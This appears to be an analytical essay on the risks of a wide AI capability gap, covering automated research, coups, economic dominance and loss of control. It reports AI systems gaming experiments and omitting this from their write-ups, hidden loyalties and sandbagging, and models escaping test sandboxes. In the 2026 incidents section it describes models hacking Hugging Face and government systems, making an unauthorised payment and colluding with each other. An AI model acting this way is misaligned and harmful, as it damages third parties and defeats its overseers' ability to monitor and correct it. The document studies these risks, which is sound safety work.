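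In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. This makes a software explosion easier to imagine, because automated AI research would be improving algorithms, the larger source of progress. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the view that experiments will be the bottleneck.

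### Evidence of limits

AI has done much worse without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique from scratch. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on that method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

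On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check all their work.

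Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the paper, even though it was probably in their training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

These results are compatible with METR's, because METR measured people working with AI and Epoch measured AI working alone. A company can double its pace while people still choose the problems and catch the mistakes. Forethought's scenario begins only when those people are no longer needed, and Epoch's test suggests that public models, at least, had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. But Epoch tested only one technique, and much of AI progress does not come from new techniques. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data contributed more than three times as much as better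 model designs, and Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the things AI can already do.

Another possible explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic is that it got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled and then stayed constant.

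The two explanations have different consequences for capability gaps. If a one-off change of method makes a company's capabilities grow at a faster exponential rate, a fixed lag produces a larger ratio between the leader's capabilities and the follower's than before, but that ratio then stays constant. If AI's contribution compounds, the ratio keeps growing. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

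Even a one-off speed-up widens a gap if followers don't share it. If a leader advances at twice the follower's pace, the lag grows by six months every year. Followers do share some of the speed-up, because they can use the leader's public models for their own research, but only while the leader keeps releasing them. *My picture of the present in AI* says it is possible, for example, that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models.

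### The incentive to withhold

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, predicts that leaders will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. The gap between internal and public models, a few months at Anthropic in 2026, would then grow as delays got longer and faster progress made each month of delay a larger difference in capability.

Patel weighs what the leader would gain and lose by releasing a model. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access through its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. This work takes staff and time away from building the next model, and the faster research moves, the more progress the company loses with each week of delay. Patel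 also expects AI to start fully automating some office jobs within a year or two. Each release could then provoke the public and the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

However, Patel thinks a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to its current models. Releasing a model also lets competitors distil it and gives them a better research assistant.

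Withholding models would, however, reduce the leader's revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. This money pays for compute, which the leader needs for experiments as well as training. If all of Anthropic's growth came from better models, releasing each one three months later would leave its revenue 44% lower at any given time. The true cost would be smaller, since some growth comes from customers finding new uses for existing models.

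How much revenue a company loses by withholding its best model depends on how far behind its rivals are. If they are only weeks behind, customers can switch to a rival that releases its best model. A company far ahead could sell a model just good enough to beat the competition and keep a much stronger one for itself, while losing little revenue. A wide gap therefore reduces the revenue lost by withholding models, and withholding them helps to maintain the gap.

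Revenue takes months or years to turn into working data centres. If progress stays near its present pace, a leader that stops selling its best models will eventually have less compute than one that keeps selling them. But in a software explosion lasting four months, money earned during the explosion would arrive too late to buy many chips, and the leader could use the chips that serve customers to run automated AI researchers instead.

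So far, companies have not behaved as Patel predicts. Anthropic released three Fable models between June and November 2026. In November it also had a stronger unreleased model, but a developer that releases regularly usually will. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included, and that the public models alone could be read as a single jump. If delays before release do get longer, followers and governments will have even less evidence of how fast the leader is moving.

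## How a leader could misuse a large advantage

A leader with much stronger AI than anyone else still has to turn it into power over other people. It could try to take over its own country's government, or to become so rich or so well armed that other states have to obey it. Taking over the government requires a smaller lead than dominating other states, and some ways AI could help with a takeover require no lead.

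### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can resign and workers can strike, so anyone planning a coup has to win supporters first. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as military research, strategy and hacking. The paper warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities useful for seizing power.

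A leader does not need a capability advantage to misuse AI that is openly loyal to them. Suppose an army replaces its soldiers with robots that put the president's orders above the law. The robots only have to be good enough to do the soldiers' job, and it doesn't matter if every other country has the same ones. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to speed up purchases of military robots, and fear that governments would skip the safeguards in a crisis.

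An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. If the company uses its AI systems to develop their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and end up in products the government buys. A hidden loyalty doesn't strictly require a capability gap, but a gap makes it harder to catch. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought that any such deception at that time would be basic and easy to discover, but they expect both concealment and detection to improve. Auditors with much weaker AI than the developer could then miss what the developer's AI has hidden. If one developer is far ahead of all the others, there may be no outsider with the expertise to check its models, and the armed forces may have no other supplier. Auditors are already at some disadvantage, as METR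 was when it studied Anthropic.

If everyone had equally good AI for planning, persuasion and hacking, rival groups could keep one another in check. A small group with exclusive access to far better AI could outmanoeuvre its opponents. It could also use that AI to secretly make other AI systems loyal to it, or to work out which of the army's systems would obey an illegal order.

Such a group could have an enormous AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion people, and even the low figure is far larger than the staff of any intelligence service.

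A small part of an army can carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues mention coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana that succeeded because other forces did not intervene. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be. Machines that replaced soldiers would have that loyalty only if somebody built it in. Davidson and colleagues describe the opportunity for a coup but make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so their argument does not give a probability.

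### Concentration between companies and inside them

Exclusive access can arise when one company pulls ahead of the others, or when a few people inside a company have better AI than their colleagues.

By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The same three companies still led in late 2026. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink. Frontier development costs were rising 2.5-fold a year, and by one estimate the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons, which could put the merged project many years ahead.

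They also list evidence against their view. Their data on the most expensive models include four developers from before 2020 and over twenty since. The compute needed to reach a given performance was falling threefold a year, so poorer developers could often match a frontier model one or two years later. In 2026 the gap was smaller, with followers only months behind. But if automated research caused a software explosion, a four-month lag could be like having GPT-2 when a rival has ChatGPT.

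Employees of AI companies have fairly broad access to new models today. They can use versions with few safety restrictions some months before the public gets restricted ones. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to limit their own staff's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and they expect chief executives to insist on an exemption for themselves. Automating research would narrow access further, because a company would no longer need thousands of researchers using its best models.

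Executives also decide who gets the chips. OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% on AIME, a mathematics competition, with little computation per question and about 80% with a lot. An executive who diverts chips to a private project can get much better results from the same model than a colleague can. Outsiders might not notice. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, developers did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A model with a hidden loyalty could also deliberately underperform on tests.

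Comparisons between companies don't reveal this kind of gap. Two companies could have equally capable AI while the two heads have far better AI than anyone else in the country. The companies' rivalry would protect the public only if one company noticed what the other was doing and had the means and the will to stop it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without using force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the observation that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. Once AI and robots can do all human work, however, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger. (Most economists do not expect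 AI to accelerate growth that much, as Forethought acknowledges.)

In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else together produces 40. With k = 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

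| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The others never get poorer, and their output nearly triples, but the leader's output grows a hundredfold. The formula breaks down in year 17, when the leader's output would become infinite.

The example treats the leader and the others as two closed economies. If countries trade, the growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so a country with 25% of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow the other 75% by cutting itself off. The leader, or a bloc that it heads, has to start with more than half. The United States and its allies already produce that much. The United States might also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during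 the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio between America and everyone else, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips alone involves many countries. Forethought imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged, and argues that a country expecting to double its economy every year could accept that loss for a while. But this assumes equal losses, and a leader that imported its chip-making machines could lose more than its rivals.

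The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology would spread to other countries. At first, most of the world's factories and manual workers would be outside the leading country, so AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, leaving the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that its own companies were competing to make. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

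It suggests two situations in which somebody might make that effort. An alliance could extend today's export controls on chips to leave its authoritarian rivals behind, or a small group that had already taken over the leading country could impose the necessary restrictions. In the second case, a coup at home would come before economic dominance abroad. The dominance might even become permanent if the leader used its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

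A single company would have a harder time overtaking the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, the rest of the world owns $400 trillion, and the monopoly lasts another nine months. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its physical capital every month. Forethought originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI matches humans. At that rate, catching up would take almost nine years. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because a software explosion could produce much better technology first.

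### Simulating a compounding lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when an early lead grows and when it fades. The model has a leading and a following bloc, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. After that, feedback effects change the gaps between the blocs. Sytsma drew the strengths of these effects at random from wide ranges.

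In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead faded. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small, and the leader was on average about 30% richer in year 20. The length of the head start had only a moderate effect. In economies that could invest quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month head start.

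These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which a technology gap widens or narrows by itself matters most. Its range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about 62% of random draws the gap feeds on itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. These draws produced 96% of the hundredfold income gaps. A hundredfold gap arose in nearly four-fifths of the draws with a self-reinforcing technology gap, and in about a twentieth of those where the technology gap tended to close. In nearly all of that twentieth, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used its AI more widely as a result and improved it with what it learned.

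In the simulations, extreme economic dominance is therefore likely if better AI directly produces still better AI faster than others can copy it, and uncommon otherwise. The simulations also assume that the leader's AI works reliably and stays under control. According to an article summarising *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the model leaves out alliances and third countries, and measures income rather than military or political power.

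### Whether nuclear weapons would limit the leader

A country can be far richer than another and still be unable to control it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave two examples on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea, yet neither Russia nor North Korea does what Washington wants on matters it cares about deeply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side will take the greater risk.

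*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a leader could have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it was willing to bear. This is very hard to do, because a rival needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate, so an attacker would have to neutralize almost all of them at once. The rival can make this even harder with cheap measures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys. Goldstein and Salib conclude in Lawfare that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world.

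Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that deterrence would not survive. Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligence would probably let its owner disarm a nuclear rival pre-emptively, and that older militaries would be unable to compete within years. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, bases a similar conclusion on costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the defender could afford to keep up.

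That example requires prices to fall a hundredfold, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even that looks optimistic. At the two space-launch companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper production and parts, or from reducing the cost of the paperwork and security rules that make military products especially expensive.

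The argument from speed is stronger. America began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. OpenAI's paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the newest submarines would be obsolete before the last of them entered service.

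Winter-Levy accepts that the outcome depends on whether AI gives its owner new abilities faster than rivals can adapt. Better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects is especially worrying, because rivals might not notice the improvement. Large deployments of new sensors and missile defences would be visible, giving rivals time to respond. A modest lead at today's pace is therefore unlikely to overturn deterrence, but a sudden jump in capability might if the leader also built and deployed the necessary equipment before anyone reacted.

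### Attacks that nobody can rehearse

An attacker cannot test a disarming strike on the real target, so it would have to rely on simulations, which are only as good as its knowledge of systems that the other side keeps secret. Better AI would improve the attacker's predictions but would not make a real test possible. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani imagined telling the American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and might not risk the country on it even if it was probably true.

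Some strategists reply that the strike would not have to be perfect, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, which has long influenced American policy, an attacker that could destroy most of a rival's weapons would have a real advantage. Pimpale adds that the attacker might get what it wanted by threats alone. But a threat works only if the rival believes the attacker trusts its own untested plan. The United States also did not use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack.

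### Factories, rivals and control

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt that the first developer of human-level AI would dominate everyone else. One is that its lead may be too small. If AI progresses through many levels of capability, a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

Another objection is that military strength depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons, and research can speed up much more easily than construction. If physical capital doubled once a year, a software explosion lasting four months would leave the leader with only about a quarter more factories than before. Davidson and colleagues reply that a company could build up civilian industry first and convert it to military production when someone challenged it. Antitrust cases often take years, so the authorities might respond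 too late. The buildup would still take longer than the software explosion, and the factories would be hard to hide. The objection is weaker for a coup at home, because the plotters might need to control only a small part of an existing army.

Rivals may also act against the leader before its lead becomes decisive, by stealing its models or, as a last resort, sabotaging or attacking its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, while only level five would stop the most capable states. They acknowledge that AI could improve the companies' defences and that nobody knows how far rivals would go. Pimpale argues that interference works only before the leader has trained the AI that matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether cyberattacks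 would be enough, but suggests that states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's dominance.

Finally, a leader can benefit from its AI only while it stays in control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, the most likely source of a huge lead, would also make loss of control more likely, because developers would have less time to be careful. Davidson and colleagues answer that developers may learn to control AI well, which could let a few people make it serve them instead of the public. Or the AI may only pretend to be loyal, and might help carry out a coup and later take power for itself. They agree that obviously disobedient AI would deter people from attempting a coup. So the difficulty of controlling AI makes lasting human domination less likely, but it doesn't protect the people who would live under the new regime.

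### Abuses short of dominance

A leader can do a lot of harm without dominating anybody. In espionage, a short lead may be enough. A state whose AI is a few months ahead at finding weaknesses in software, or at making sense of intercepted messages, can learn its rivals' secrets, and they can't undo that loss by catching up later. Nuclear deterrence would do little to stop this, since governments are unlikely to start a nuclear war over espionage.

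Market power depends more on how many companies are near the front. In Forethought's example of the German factory, a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from its technology. If several companies with similar models competed, the factory might keep most of the gains. A company with a clear lead could also lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, or make the government so dependent on its services that regulating the company became difficult. In the United States, a monopoly is legal unless the company behaves anti-competitively. A company that limits a powerful hacking model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, also decides which organisations can use it first to find their own weaknesses. That may be a sensible precaution, but it gives a private company influence over other organisations' security.

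In politics, the gap that matters most is often the one between a government and its own citizens. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to remove that limit, so that a head of government could monitor far more people, prosecute opponents selectively and produce much more propaganda. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Nuclear weapons protect states from one another, but they would not protect citizens from their own government.

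A government could do all of this without having better AI than other countries, but it would be easier if opposition parties, courts and journalists had much weaker AI than it did, because they would be slower to notice and challenge what it was doing. Venezuela, Hungary and Poland all lost some of their democratic checks without any help from AI. In such cases an elected leader typically removes one check at a time from within the political system, so there may be no single moment at which everyone recognises a seizure of power.

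## How a leader could lose control of a far more capable model

People could lose control of an AI model even if every rival had an equally good one. A wide gap between actors could make losing control more likely and recovery harder, mainly because outsiders would be less able to notice or help fix problems in a model far more capable than their own.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an active loss of control as one in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anyone designed them to. In a passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that work in ways too fast or complex for anyone to check properly.

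Passive loss of control doesn't require a wide gap between actors, and a narrow one may encourage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition could push people to rely more and more on AI until they no longer control their own institutions, even though each AI system does what its user wants. A leader with no close rival would face less pressure to delegate, but its staff could let AI run the company's research and gradually lose the ability to understand that research.

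Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the general problem of control as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrain and stop those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. Control may still be adequate when G grows, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and it may have been inadequate all along even if G is constant.

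The gap between actors affects C_control because outsiders supply part of it, and supply less if their own AI is much weaker than the model in question.

### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

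The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The models also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers, although the company says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

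The table compares this incident with three others from the same summer. Its Medicare entry draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Model | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health system | 19 June | Internal | Read non-public program files and created a small test file; no evidence of access to patient records |
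| Unnamed government website | June | Internal | Downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds without permission |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | From the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Made a payment that nobody had authorised |
| Hugging Face | July | Mostly internal | Administrator-level access to several groups of servers, stolen credentials and some private data |

These effects are small by the standards of the loss-of-control debate. On the scale in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), all four are deviations, the mildest degree. There is no sign that any of the models kept its access. OpenAI treats the incidents more seriously. It marked the hospital data case "critical" and called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world.

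In late September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model had been due in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). There are no reports of harm outside the company. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it doesn't settle what the company may do with the model internally.

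OpenAI was not far ahead of its rivals in 2026, so the incidents show that a developer can briefly lose control of its models even without a wide lead. They do not show how much worse such incidents would be if the lead were wide.

### What staff and companies say about unreleased models

In November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

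OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its models from training onward, including when it uses them itself. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

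The staff's claims are hard to check because the sources are anonymous and the article includes no test results. Worried employees are also probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The article calls the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, but on Anthropic's own scores, its best internal model was only about 5 points ahead on average between February and September. The internal models may have improved a lot since then. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

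The incidents support Anthropic's reply, though. Keeping the strongest models inside the companies would prevent some misuse by the public, but it would not reduce the risk of break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, which models carried out during training or testing.

### Few outsiders can examine an internal model

When a company releases a model, thousands of people look for its faults, but only the company's staff and people they invite can examine an internal model. This problem comes from secrecy, so it exists even if a rival has an equally strong model. A wide gap between internal and public models makes it worse, because outsiders have nothing similar to study.

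Outsiders may not learn much even from studying a similar model. The internal model behind the Hugging Face incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders had access to something like it. But OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections in its customers' versions. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding computer systems in the same kind of test, so people who studied the product would rarely have seen the behaviour that caused the incident.

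Outsiders do notice what happens on their own computers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security system raised an alert and five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

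Later that month the research lab Transluce found signs of a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website. The agents involved seemed to come from OpenAI. Transluce also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to any company, as Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

All these discoveries depended on traces outside the company. If a model did something harmful on its developer's own computers, such as sabotaging research, outsiders would have to rely on the developer to tell them. California law now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, but they can report only what they have noticed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government, which it did by writing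 to an email address for security tips from the public. The agency did not read the message until the next day, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has begun publishing incidents under a voluntary framework, which some safety researchers think is not enough (Fortune (2026)). METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face incident independently. How much access such evaluators get depends partly on policy, and a company can grant more access without narrowing its lead.

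### Outside evaluators and defenders work with weaker AI

People increasingly use AI to test other AI and to find weaknesses in software before an attacker does. An outsider whose AI is much weaker than the leader's will miss more problems, so this mechanism depends directly on the gap between actors.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender's AI can find 80 of them, and the leader's model can find the same 80 and 15 more. After the defender repairs the 80, the leader's model can still break in through any of the other 15. If the defender had the same model, it could have repaired all 95. The leader can protect defenders in this way by sharing its model with them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

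The evidence from 2026 does not show that defenders failed because their AI was weaker. The models in the July incident exploited previously unknown flaws, some of them in Hugging Face's software. But they also found unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI had some of the strongest AI in the world, which it could have used to look for those flaws first.

Outside evaluators have had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests run by other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI attributes this to the test conditions, which used reduced safeguards, and says that testing standards need to improve as models become more capable. This improvement would be necessary even if the evaluators had equally strong AI.

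A leader's staff also have to oversee a model that may be better than they are at many of the tasks they are checking. OpenAI found in its evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This gap between the model and its overseers would remain even if every other company had an equally good model.

### Nobody else could contain an escaped model

A model has fully escaped if it runs on computers that its developer does not control. The gap between actors matters most in this case. If several companies and governments had equally capable AI, they could use it to trace the escaped model, fix the flaws it was exploiting and block its attacks. They would also have far more chips than the model could easily steal. If the escaped model was far more capable than other developers' models, only the leader would have anything comparable, and the leader's remaining copies might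 share the fault that caused the escape.

The July incident gives some idea of how copies of a model might behave. Agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated, and one that had first objected continued after another agent gave it permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A leader could not count on the model's other copies to fight an escaped copy, but they might not all help the escaped copy either.

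*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse and loss that is impossible to reverse. A wide capability gap could make a costly recovery impossible. People with only weaker AI could still shut down data centres and disconnect networks, because these measures depend more on authority than on clever software. But the measures would be very expensive, and they would work only if people knew where the model was running.

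The gap would also have to last. If followers were three to seven months behind, as most measurements in 2026 suggest, they would soon have models as good as the escaped one was when it escaped. The escaped model would have to improve itself to stay ahead, which would take a lot of computing power, or do irreversible damage before they caught up.

None of the 2026 incidents tested this mechanism. The agents were part of OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI could stop the runs and lock away the internal model's weights. Controlled experiments are not much more informative. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found only two suitable studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running on their own. One suggested that they can and the other that they can't, so the paper rated the evidence "speculative".

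### Fast progress leaves little time to learn

People usually make a technology safer by finding out what went wrong and changing the next version. If models improve quickly, developers have less time to do this at each level of capability. That time depends on the leader's speed, so a leader one week ahead of its rival would have the same amount of time as a leader three years ahead, if both leaders progressed at the same pace.

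The delays in recognising problems in 2026 were long even for the current pace of AI development. OpenAI staff saw early signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. OpenAI did not discover the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June until September, the same month it launched GPT-6 Astra, the successor to the model family involved.

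In the software explosion that Forethought considers possible, three years of progress take four months, which is nine times the normal pace. If it took 54 days to find a problem, as it may have done with the Medicare breach, the leader's models would advance in that time by

54 × 9 = 486 days

or about 16 months of progress at the normal pace. The lesson would then be about a model several generations old.

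Published research takes even longer. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues covers 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judge the evidence for an active loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. None of the studies gives strong grounds for predicting how the models would behave in the real world. Realistic experiments on the most dangerous abilities may be too risky to run.

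Developers can slow down to gain more time for safety work. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A developer with a long lead could pause for longer without being overtaken, if it was willing to give up some of that lead.

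The gap between actors affects who can learn from whom. Followers can study the leader's mistakes before they reach the same level, provided that the leader publishes them. OpenAI's account of July warned other developers in this way, and OpenAI expects many of their models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from. If several companies are close together, they can at least share what they learn about problems that are new to all of them.

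### Whether a wide gap could make control easier

So far, nobody has permanently lost control of an AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current systems have some of the abilities that undermine control but are not capable enough for a full loss of control. If that is right, the incidents of 2026 gave developers a chance to learn before a full loss of control was possible. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluations.

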